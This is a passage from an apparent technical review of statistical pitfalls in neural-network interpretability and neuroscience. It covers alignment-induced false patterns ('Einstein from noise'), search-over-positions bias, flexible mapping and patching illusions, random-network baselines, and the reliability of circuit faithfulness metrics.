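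Jaca and colleagues also used the Hausdorff distance, which ignores order. It measures how far each state in either run is from the nearest state in the other run, and takes the largest of these gaps. For the two solutions above, it would be zero if each step produced the same state in either order. In real activations it would not be exactly zero, because the state at the price step also depends on whether the quantity came before it. A high DTW cost combined with a small Hausdorff distance could therefore point to reordering, although Jaca and colleagues did not use the two distances for this purpose. The Hausdorff distance can also be small when one solution repeats some steps, so a researcher would still need to read the texts.

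Another possibility is to use a separate reference for each order. Okun proposes a similar extension for brain recordings, in which each trial could follow one of several response patterns. Three steps that can come in any order would need six references, which is manageable, but five would need 120.

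## How can aligning data create a pattern that is not there?

Realignment methods shift or warp each trial to best fit a reference waveform. They find a best fit even when a trial contains no response. Averaging normally removes noise because the noise is unrelated across trials. But matching every trial to the same reference lines up the stretches of noise that happen to resemble it, so averaging no longer removes them.

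### Einstein from noise

The standard demonstration starts with a photograph of Einstein and a large set of images that contain only noise. A researcher shifts each noise image to where it best matches the photograph, then averages the shifted images. The average looks like Einstein. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2026) explains why for one-dimensional signals, and the argument extends to images.

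Let $x$ be the reference, with $d$ samples, and let $n_1,\dots,n_M$ be recordings of pure noise. $T_\ell$ shifts a signal by $\ell$ samples, and samples that drop off one end return at the other. The researcher finds the shift of the reference that best matches each recording, moves the recording back by that amount and averages:

$$\hat R_i=\arg\max_{\ell}\,\langle n_i,\,T_\ell x\rangle,\qquad \hat x=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}T_{-\hat R_i}\,n_i$$

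The angle brackets mean multiplying two signals sample by sample and adding up the products. Apart from the wrap-around, this is one round of Woody's method.

The simplest reference is a single spike, such as 0, 1, 0, 0. To match a recording to it, we shift the recording so that the largest of its four samples is in second place. The noise recording 0.3, −1.1, 0.8, −0.2 becomes −1.1, 0.8, −0.2, 0.3. The largest of four independent noise values with a standard deviation of 1 is 1.03 on average, so the average of many shifted recordings approaches −0.34, 1.03, −0.34, −0.34, which has the shape of the reference. Without the shifts, the average would approach zero everywhere.

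The same thing happens with other shapes. The match between the final average and the reference is

$$\langle \hat x, x\rangle=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_{\ell}\,\langle n_i,\,T_\ell x\rangle$$

The match between noise and the reference is zero on average at any fixed shift, but alignment picks the largest match among several shifts, which is above zero on average. Balanov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average of the aligned noise correlates positively with the reference whatever the noise's distribution, even when neighbouring samples depend on one another, as in EEG.

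They prove more for Gaussian noise that is independent from sample to sample. Any signal is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks fall). As the number of recordings grows, the phase of every wave in the average converges to its phase in the reference, provided the reference contains that wave. For wave $k$, the mean squared error is approximately

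$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\phi_{\hat x}[k]-\phi_x[k]\big|^2\;\approx\;\frac{C_k}{M}$$

where $C_k$ is a constant. The magnitudes converge to values above zero, though not necessarily to those of the reference. Phases largely determine where the edges and contours of a picture lie, which is why the average looks like Einstein without being an exact copy.

More data therefore makes the false pattern clearer. If the reference is a single spike among 1,000 samples, the typical phase error falls from about 8 degrees with 2,500 noise recordings to about 4 degrees with 10,000. A cleaner average is not good evidence of a real response, because aligning and averaging more noise also produces one.

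A second theorem covers long signals and references that spread their strength over many frequencies. As $d$ grows, the average approaches the reference multiplied by

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln d}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the squares of the reference's samples add up to 1. The factor is roughly the largest of $d$ independent noise values, so it increases with the number of shifts to choose from.

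### The HIV dispute

In 2013, this effect was at the centre of a dispute in cryo-electron microscopy, which is used to work out a molecule's shape from very noisy images of many frozen copies. Youdong Mao and colleagues had published a three-dimensional structure of the protein complex on the surface of HIV. Richard Henderson, Marin van Heel and Sriram Subramaniam each responded in the same journal. Henderson's title included the phrase "Einstein from noise", and van Heel's referred to finding the HIV proteins "in random noise". According to Balanov and colleagues, the main question was whether the images contained the molecule or only noise. Mao and colleagues defended the structure in a reply.

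A resemblance to the expected molecule could not show that the images contained it, because noise aligned to a reference would produce one too. Splitting the images into two halves and comparing their averages wouldn't help if the researcher aligned both halves to the same reference, because both averages would resemble that reference and therefore each other.

Balanov and colleagues recommend independent reconstructions and smooth references. Smoothness helps because a frequency that is missing from the reference has no influence on the best shift, so if the noise is independent and Gaussian, averaging still removes it at that frequency. Sharp detail that appears in the average but not in the reference is therefore better evidence of a real pattern than a match between the two.

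### Repeating the match and discarding trials

Woody's method updates its reference after every round, but a bad starting reference can still bias the result. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2025), in *Expectation-maximization for multi-reference alignment*, tested this with 20,000 noisy, randomly shifted copies of a picture of Newton. They ran two methods for 200 rounds, starting from the picture of Einstein. One chose the best shift for each image, as Woody's does. The other, expectation-maximization, averaged over all shifts, weighted by their probability. In the noisiest conditions, both produced an image closer to Einstein than to Newton.

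With somewhat less noise (a variance 200 times the average power of the picture), the estimate from expectation-maximization first became more like Newton but began to deteriorate after about 50 rounds. By then it resembled Newton, so the noise lined up with it and added a corrupted copy. Balanov and colleagues call this the "Ghost of Newton". A researcher who repeats the procedure until the result stops changing could therefore get a worse answer than by stopping after about 50 rounds. Using a small batch of the data in each round made the result less dependent on the starting picture, with comparable accuracy.

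Discarding trials can also create a pattern that is not there, even without any shifting. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Model Bias Underlying the Phenomenon of "Einstein from Noise"*, analyse the bias that arises when a researcher averages only the noise images that best match a reference. This bias depends on the number of images, their size and how many the researcher keeps.

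For example, if we have 1,000 noise recordings of 100 samples each and keep the 100 that best match a reference, their average will have a correlation of about 0.87 with the reference. The top tenth of a Gaussian distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the average recording contains the reference at that strength, while averaging shrinks the noise in every other direction to a tenth of its original size. Removing EEG trials because they don't look like the expected response risks creating that response from noise in the same way.

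### The largest of fifty tokens

The activations at most tokens vary for reasons unrelated to the step a researcher is looking for. A search for the best position can pick up this variation just as it would pick up measurement noise, which a network does not have.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain direction in activation space marks a step but doesn't know at which token the step occurs. They project the activations at all 50 tokens of each prompt onto the direction, keep the largest value, and average these values over prompts. Now suppose that the direction is random, and the projections are independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average is the expected maximum of $n=50$ noise values:

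$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz\approx 2.25$$

where $\varphi$ is the Gaussian density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a single value is below $z$. The result increases with the number of positions:

| Positions searched | Average of the largest value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 600 (50 tokens in each of 12 layers) | 3.09 |

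The theorem's factor $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ gives 2.80 for 50 positions, which is too high because the factor is accurate only when $d$ is very large.

With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is about 0.05, so a test against zero would give an overwhelmingly significant result. Adding prompts shrinks the standard error, but the average stays near 2.25. If the researcher aligns the prompts at their largest values and plots the average around that point, the plot shows a sharp peak on a flat background, just as it would if they had removed the jitter from a real event.

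Aligning prompts at their peak values also affects comparisons between prompts of different lengths. With pure noise, the peak averages 1.87 in prompts of 20 tokens and 2.51 in prompts of 100 tokens. The longer prompts would seem to contain a stronger signal only because they have more positions to search.

Choosing a position and measuring the effect there with the same data is circular analysis. The saliency masks that guide some schemas raise a similar concern. The right baseline for a search over positions is the value the same search finds when there is no effect, which here is 2.25.

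### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Researchers also search for the best fit when they compare a network with a proposed algorithm, because they have to match parts of the activations to the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds this match by learning a rotation of the activation space. The score, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

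Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function. They proved that such a function can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that every layer has, for each possible answer, some activation that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

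Roughly, the theorem holds because a layer that preserves the whole input contains everything needed to calculate the algorithm's variables. A sufficiently flexible function can do that calculation itself and, after a swap, produce an activation that leads the network to the required answer. The function then implements the algorithm, whether or not the network uses it.

Sutter and colleagues used the name-completion task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. A flexible map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

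The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare this result to extreme overfitting. When they tested the maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. This is a good reason to prefer linear maps, but they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have contributed part of the answer.

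The flexible maps did well on new prompts that reused familiar names, so holding out prompts was too weak a test. It can also be too weak a test for schemas when all the prompts come from the same templates.

### Patches that use a dormant route

Even a linear method can create an effect that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. This patch is the DAS swap with a single unit vector $v$. It adds $(p_A-p_B)\,v$ to the activation on prompt B, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the projections of the activations on prompts A and B onto $v$.

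Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the output, but it is zero on both prompts. Prompt A has the activation (1, 0) and prompt B has (−1, 0). Patching along the diagonal $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1 and the output changes, although that coordinate carried no information on either prompt. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on GPT-2 small and found directions of this kind in a feed-forward layer that contributes little to name completion. They did not reject the method as a whole, because they also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments supported.

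In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had tested for the problem by removing the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checking whether the effect became much smaller. Wu and colleagues showed that this test also rejects a sound direction. In a toy network that copies its input, patching the unit that carries the signal changes the output from 1 to 5. After the ignored part of that direction is removed, patching raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would classify the unit as an illusion.

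They also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the feed-forward directions produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, while the model completes 91.6% of ordinary prompts correctly. Makelov and colleagues had relied more on changes in the logit difference, which can be large even when the model's answer stays the same.

The reply shows that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones, but a successful patch can't either. In the two-coordinate example, the patch changes the output by creating a state that neither prompt produced. The token positions that HyperDAS selected are ambiguous in the same way.

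### Structure in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis that tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some locations seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats this demonstration with the language model BERT. After giving BERT random weights, the researchers found nominally significant correlations between its activations and the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for multiple tests would remove these correlations. But a classifier trained on the random activations also did better than chance, and the correction doesn't address that result.

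They then compared trained models with 100 randomised versions. In the sentiment test, classifiers did better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from classifiers trained on the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

Another test used a Pythia model's activations to predict the coordinates of places. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and this fell to 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training added some information about location.

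Much of the information about sentiment and grammar is already in the words, and random layers preserve some of it, so these results don't mean that the trained layers lack it. A random network therefore shows how much a method can find without any learned computation. In realignment, a repeated name gives the network similar input at both mentions, so a search could line up prompts at the second "John" even in a network that had never learned to use it.

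*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as random baselines and limits on the flexibility of classifiers, are statistical remedies. This is its reply to the possible objection that better methods would solve the problem without more statistics. However, comparing a method with random networks doesn't show which of two explanations is right when both fit equally well. For example, if two components each copy the input and either is enough to produce the output, a circuit with only one of them is completely faithful, whichever one it is.

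### Testing a warp on other units

Williams and colleagues guard against false patterns by estimating each trial's warp from some neurons and testing it on others. They can't leave a neuron out entirely, because they need some of its activity to estimate its reference waveform. Nor can they leave out a whole trial, because they need some of its activity to estimate the warp. So they divide the neurons and the trials separately:

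| | Training trials | Test trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Training neurons** | used to fit both warps and reference waveforms | used to fit the warps |
| **Test neurons** | used to fit the reference waveforms | used only for the test |

About 73% of the neurons and 73% of the trials are used for training. The rest are split evenly between a validation set, used to choose settings, and a test set. For each type of warping function, the researchers fit 100 models with different penalties, pick the one that does best on the validation set, and run only that one on the test set. They repeat this with new random divisions of the data. They always leave out a neuron's entire trial because noise at neighbouring moments is correlated, so scattered time points would not be independent.

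The same division would work for prompts and attention heads, but the result would be harder to interpret. Because all heads use the same residual stream, a held-out head may share much of its irrelevant variation with the heads used to compute the warp.

In the fifty-token example, suppose a researcher chooses the token with the largest projection onto one direction and then measures its projection onto another. If the two projections have a correlation of $r$ and there is no real event, the second projection averages $2.25\,r$ at that token. This is zero for independent projections, 0.67 for a correlation of 0.3 and about 2 for a correlation of 0.9. A peak in a held-out unit shows that the units have something in common at that token, but they could all be responding to an unusual word or a comma.

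Dependence between units is less of a problem when researchers hold out prompts, because the network processes each prompt separately. Researchers can use the held-out prompts to test whether a direction or reference waveform applies to new text. This test alone doesn't validate the position chosen on each new prompt, because that position has to be estimated from the prompt's own activations.

### Giving noise the same freedom

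The most direct safeguard is to run the whole analysis, including the search for the best shift or position, on data that lack the event. If the shifts from the real data were reused on noise, the noise would average out to zero and the test would be too easy to pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the real data and $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(B)}$ are the scores on $B$ sets of null data, the p-value is

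$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

In the fifty-token example, suppose the real direction gives 2.6 and 20 random directions all give between 2.1 and 2.4. The p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048, the smallest possible with 20 null runs. The effect above the null is about 0.35, much less than 2.6.

This safeguard can work even when units depend strongly on one another, as long as the null data preserve that dependence. Williams and colleagues describe a simple null for spikes that does not preserve it, though they did not apply this null in their study. It generates random spikes for each neuron separately, using that neuron's average firing rate, which removes any fluctuations that neurons share. A flexible warp might fit those fluctuations in real data even if the timing never varied, and comparing the real data with the null data would then make the warp look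 justified.

Control prompts would be a better choice for a network. To test a signal for repeated names, a researcher could use similar prompts with three different names and run the same search for the best position. This keeps the network and its internal dependencies the same while removing the repetition. If the realigned peak is just as high with these prompts, it does not represent repetition.

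Shuffling can also be useful, depending on what the researcher shuffles. Moving all the activations in a prompt by the same number of tokens achieves nothing, because realignment can undo it. Shuffling the words and running the model again disrupts the order of events, but produces strange text that may cause unusual activations. When the claim is about a difference between two groups of prompts, shuffling the group labels is cleaner because it leaves every activation unchanged. The researcher can then repeat the realignment for the new groups.

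### Several references and fixed choices

Because aligned noise takes on the shape of the reference, a researcher should repeat the alignment from several different starting shapes, including implausible ones. If each result resembles its own starting shape, the pattern came from the references. If the results all converge on the same shape, the data probably contain that shape.

Agreement across starting references doesn't establish what the shared pattern is. In EEG trials with strong alpha waves, different references could all lead to the alpha rhythm. When a network's units depend strongly on one another, many starting directions could lead to the same dominant source of variation. Checking for agreement is therefore better protection against a bad starting point than evidence for a particular step.

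Researchers can also create a false result by trying many analyses and reporting the best. With three possible anchors, three types of warping function and four layers, there are 36 analyses. If there is no effect and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is

$$1-0.95^{36}\approx 84\%$$

Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the figure would usually be lower, but it would still be well above 5%. The same problem arises if a researcher looks at the averages, picks the most promising time window and runs only one test.

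The remedy is to write down the anchor, the range of allowed shifts, the type of warp, the layers, the null data and the measure of success before running the final test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports registering analyses in advance but exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Researchers can explore on one set of prompts, then run the fixed analysis once on a new set that uses different templates and names. Collecting new data this way is easier with a language model than with people because new prompts are easy to produce. The method works however strongly the units depend on one another.

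## Does a circuit averaged over many prompts describe any one of them?

The checks above guard against finding a pattern in noise. Averaging can also mislead when every prompt contains a real pattern but the patterns differ. An average of early and late brain responses can have two humps even though no single trial does. Similarly, an averaged circuit can combine two sets of connections that the network never uses together.

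Researchers usually build a circuit from the edges with the largest attribution scores, averaged over all prompts, and report its faithfulness on new prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* measures faithfulness as

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(G)$ is the logit difference of the full model, $m(C)$ is the same quantity with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the baseline, with everything replaced by activations from a contrasting prompt. A score of 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the baseline, but scores can be negative or above 1. Researchers often enlarge a circuit until its score reaches about 0.8.

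This workflow assumes the network handles all the prompts the same way, and it can return only one circuit. Suppose half the prompts depend on edge A and the other half on edge B, and each edge scores 6 where the network uses it and 0 elsewhere. Both edges average 3, so a cut-off of 2 keeps both. The circuit is perfectly faithful on every prompt, but each prompt uses only half of it. If only one prompt in ten depends on B, B averages 0.6 and the cut-off removes it. The circuit then fails completely on those prompts, but its average faithfulness is still 0.9.

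### Two tasks in one circuit

To test this assumption, the researchers mixed two tasks. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 300 additions, such as "10 + 50 =", and 300 entity-binding prompts, which list the contents of two boxes and ask what is in one of them. They kept the top 5% of edges, roughly 50,000 in this model, as the circuit and tested it on 200 new prompts for each task. They did the same for circuits found on one task alone.

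| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, so the tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. The mixed circuit does well on both, and its scores alone would give no reason to suspect that it combines two mechanisms.

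The circuits' edges support this interpretation. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. If the network had a third mechanism that served both tasks, we would expect more edges that are in neither single-task circuit.

Both mechanisms seem to fit in the mixed circuit because the arithmetic circuit had many more edges than it needed. The three circuits are about the same size, so the mixed one contains only about 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it is equally faithful on arithmetic. With a limit well below 5%, the mixed circuit might not have been able to include enough edges for both tasks.

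The same pattern appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with this scoring method, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. With a cruder method, the arithmetic and entity-binding mixture scored 0.71 and 0.08, so it covered only one task. Averaging can merge two mechanisms, but it doesn't always do so.

A circuit found on a mixture of two tasks can describe one of them fairly well even when that task supplies less than half of the prompts. One experiment on GPT-2 small mixed name completion with a task that requires continuing a repeated sequence. Once name-completion prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit found on the mixture was 88% as faithful on them as a circuit found on name completion alone.

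### Variants of one task

Nobody would mix additions and boxes by accident, but prompts for a single task may also call for different mechanisms. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as the number of items, the wording or the kind of name. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the prompts of related variants. When they tested the circuit from variant $i$ on variant $j$, they calculated its shortfall as

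$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

where $D_j$ is the set of test prompts for variant $j$. Both circuits face the same prompts, so a hard variant doesn't create a shortfall by itself. The researchers counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the variation they saw when they resampled the test prompts. They compared 136 pairs over three models:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
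|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, but only 3 of the 21 name-completion pairs transferred both ways.

One-way transfer may mean that one mechanism contains the other. In Llama, the circuit found on name-completion prompts with three people scores 0.98 on those prompts and 0.98 on ordinary two-person prompts. The circuit found on two-person prompts scores 0.90 on those prompts but only 0.57 on three-person prompts. The three-person mechanism could include everything needed for two people, or the two mechanisms could be different but share some parts. Because both explanations fit these scores, the 86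 one-way pairs are weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

Counting shared edges doesn't resolve the question. Overlap here is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of 0.58. So in most pairs, switching variants changed the edges only slightly more than switching to a different sample of prompts did.

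The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction had a lower median overlap, 0.45, and are better evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them compare prompts with ordinary names to prompts with labels such as "Person X", each in a different model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scores 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for labels. The circuit for labels scores 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the circuit for names.

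However, some of the failures are slight. In one pair, the entity-binding questions are about the fourth and the eighth of eight boxes. In Qwen2.5, the eighth-box circuit scores 0.92 on fourth-box questions, while the dedicated circuit scores 0.98. The gap of 5.9 percentage points is just above this pair's limit of 5.3. A circuit that reproduces 92% of the behaviour would pass most tests of faithfulness.

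### New samples and new wording

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts of the same kind. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when they reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt.

Some resampling variance comes from the scoring method. The basic attribution score uses a single slope, whereas integrated gradients, the main method in the mixed-task experiments, averages several. This method moves the input in $K$ small steps from a contrasting prompt to the original one, then multiplies the average slope by the total change in the activation:

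$$I_{\text{IG}}=\big(a^K-a^0\big)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

Here $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps, $a^k$ is the activation at that point, and $M$ is the metric. The study proposes using conductance instead, which multiplies each slope by the change in the activation during the same step:

$$I_{\text{cond}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

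Suppose an activation rises by 1, 3 and 1 in three steps, and the metric's slope with respect to it is 1, 0 and 1 in those steps. The metric rises by 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is the value conductance gives. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change of 5 by the average slope of two thirds and gives 3.3, because it also counts the large middle step, which had no effect. A second activation rises by 1 in each step with a slope of 1 throughout, and both methods correctly give its effect as 3. Integrated gradients therefore ranks the first activation above the second, although the second has the larger effect.

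The researchers prove that conductance ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions. Later layers of a transformer combine contributions in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking there. In their comparison of circuits from several samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from the same data, conductance gave circuits that overlapped as much as or more than those from integrated gradients. Conductance's circuits were not consistently more faithful, so its clearest benefit is stability.

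Better scoring didn't remove the effect of wording. In one experiment, GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs after beginnings such as "The senators like to watch television shows and" or "The teachers the parent". The researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts separately. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between the groups. Noise in the single-prompt circuits is unlikely to have caused the split, because circuits within a group overlapped so much. A shift in token position is also unlikely to have caused it, because the scores are pooled over positions.

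A circuit found on one prompt can reverse the model's preference on another. On the prompt about teachers, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. With only the circuit found on that prompt, the difference was 0.07. With only the circuit from the prompt about senators, it was −0.22, so the model favoured the wrong forms. The researchers chose this one pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

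They also tested whether training a model to have few nonzero weights forces it to reuse one circuit for every wording. Among these models, the sparser ones had more overlap between their circuits for different templates. But their circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the models may have been using the same parts for more purposes.

### When the denominator is small

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how the faithfulness of Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit varied between prompts. The circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the faithfulness scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

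Such extreme scores can come from the division. Suppose that the full model and the circuit have these logit differences on three prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 3.60 | 90% |
| B | 4.00 | 3.40 | 85% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.41 | 4,100% |

The circuit is off by 0.4 on both A and C, but its score on C looks much worse because the full model barely prefers either name there. Averaging the three scores gives 1,425%, while averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 7.41/8.01, or about 93%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher percentages for the same circuit.

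*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* provides evidence that small denominators cause most of the extreme scores. The researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt, which ruled out interference from other prompts, but some scores were still extreme. These mostly came from prompts on which the full model had only a weak preference, which makes the denominator small. The absolute gap between the circuit and the model tended to be smaller on these prompts, so the extreme scores did not reflect large errors in the circuits.

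The prompts also differed in a real way, in that attribution was spread over more edges where the model's preference was weak. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captured a smaller share of the attribution on those prompts. A small circuit can also match the model by coincidence. On one prompt, the relative error was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 in larger circuits. This makes a score for one prompt at one circuit size hard to interpret.

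The researchers recommend averaging before dividing, which gives less weight to prompts with weak preferences, but this lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model has a logit difference of 4 on two prompts and the circuit has 2 on one and 6 on the other, the score is a perfect 100%, although the circuit is off by half each time. Dividing the average absolute error by the model's average logit difference avoids both problems, and would give an error of 50% here and about 17% for the three prompts in the table.

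Small denominators also don't explain everything Miller and colleagues saw. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of about 3.6 on this task, so a near-zero denominator should be rare. The outliers may be artefacts, but a 50-point range across the middle half of prompts probably reflects real differences in how well the circuit fits. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

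### What ablation leaves in place

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues tested several methods on the same name-completion circuit, and scores were substantially higher when they ablated edges instead of whole components. The median was well over 100% when they ablated edges at specific token positions, which best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. Scores were lower when they ablated at every token, or when they took the replacement values from a single contrasting prompt instead of an average.

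The choice of replacement value can determine whether an edge counts as part of a circuit. One example is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a short program instead of training, so researchers know exactly how it works. At each token, it outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries information to an attention head, but the network uses only the information about token positions. If researchers replace the edge's value with its value from another text of the same length, the output doesn't change, because the positions are the same. By that test, the edge isn't part of the circuit. If they replace the value with zeros, the network loses the positions, and the edge appears essential.

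Both answers are right, because the two tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once researchers also specify the ablation and the metric. In name completion, ablating with zeros tests whether the circuit includes the mechanism that makes the network output a name at all. Ablating with averages over similar prompts doesn't test this, because the averages leave that mechanism in place.

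If two prompts share a step that ablation does not change, their circuits may seem unrelated because the circuits contain only the parts that differ.

### Parts that recur and parts that are specific

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests circuits for consistency and specificity, which faithfulness doesn't measure. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter from one prompt to the next. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

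The researchers tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of a model's parts as the circuit for that prompt. The task circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these single-prompt circuits. They measured consistency as the share of a single-prompt circuit that also belonged to the task circuit.

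For specificity, let $L_A(B)$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researchers remove the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

$$L_A(A)-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}L_A(B)$$

Suppose performance on addition drops 60 points when the addition circuit is removed, and an average of 59 points when another task's circuit is removed instead. The gap is only 1 point, so the addition circuit matters mostly because it contains parts that any task would need.

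The researchers did the analysis twice, once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the parts, and once with single neurons within those blocks.

| Unit | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The same whole components recur from prompt to prompt, so an average over components describes most of what happens on any one prompt. It also describes much of what happens on other tasks, because the components are not very specific to the task. Neurons are specific to the task, but the same ones seldom recur, so an average over neuron scores describes very little of what happens on any one prompt.

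Feed-forward blocks explain much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were feed-forward blocks, although such blocks make up only about 4% of the model's components. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token. When two task circuits were compared, removing the components found in only one of them usually harmed other tasks as much as that circuit's own task. Addition was an exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy without the components unique to its circuit, while the other tasks lost 25%.

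The researchers respond to their own criticism by suggesting that reuse may be a property of the network rather than a failure of the method. A model may develop general steps, such as looking up an earlier item, and apply them to many tasks. The shared components would then be worth studying in their own right. This is plausible, but a shared component doesn't establish a shared step, because a feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons and different tasks could use different ones.

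Suppose a network uses ten neurons on one prompt and ten others on a second prompt, all in the same two blocks. The overlap is complete if we count blocks and zero if we count neurons, so saying that two prompts use the same circuit means little without stating the unit. In Gemma-2-2B, researchers tried features as an intermediate unit. Features are patterns of activity that a separate network learns to extract, and they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

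Overlap also depends on the scoring method. Two methods applied to the same task gave component circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks, both scored with integrated gradients, overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so low overlap between two prompts is convincing only if both were scored the same way.

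### A circuit for each template, or none for the task?

These studies all find that one averaged circuit can hide differences between prompts, but they differ on what to do about it. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for every name-completion prompt and found that the circuits formed clear clusters. The circuits clustered by the order of the two names in GPT-2 small and by the prompts' wording in Pythia-160M. The researchers then chose one representative circuit for each cluster and set out to explain each cluster rather than the task as a whole.

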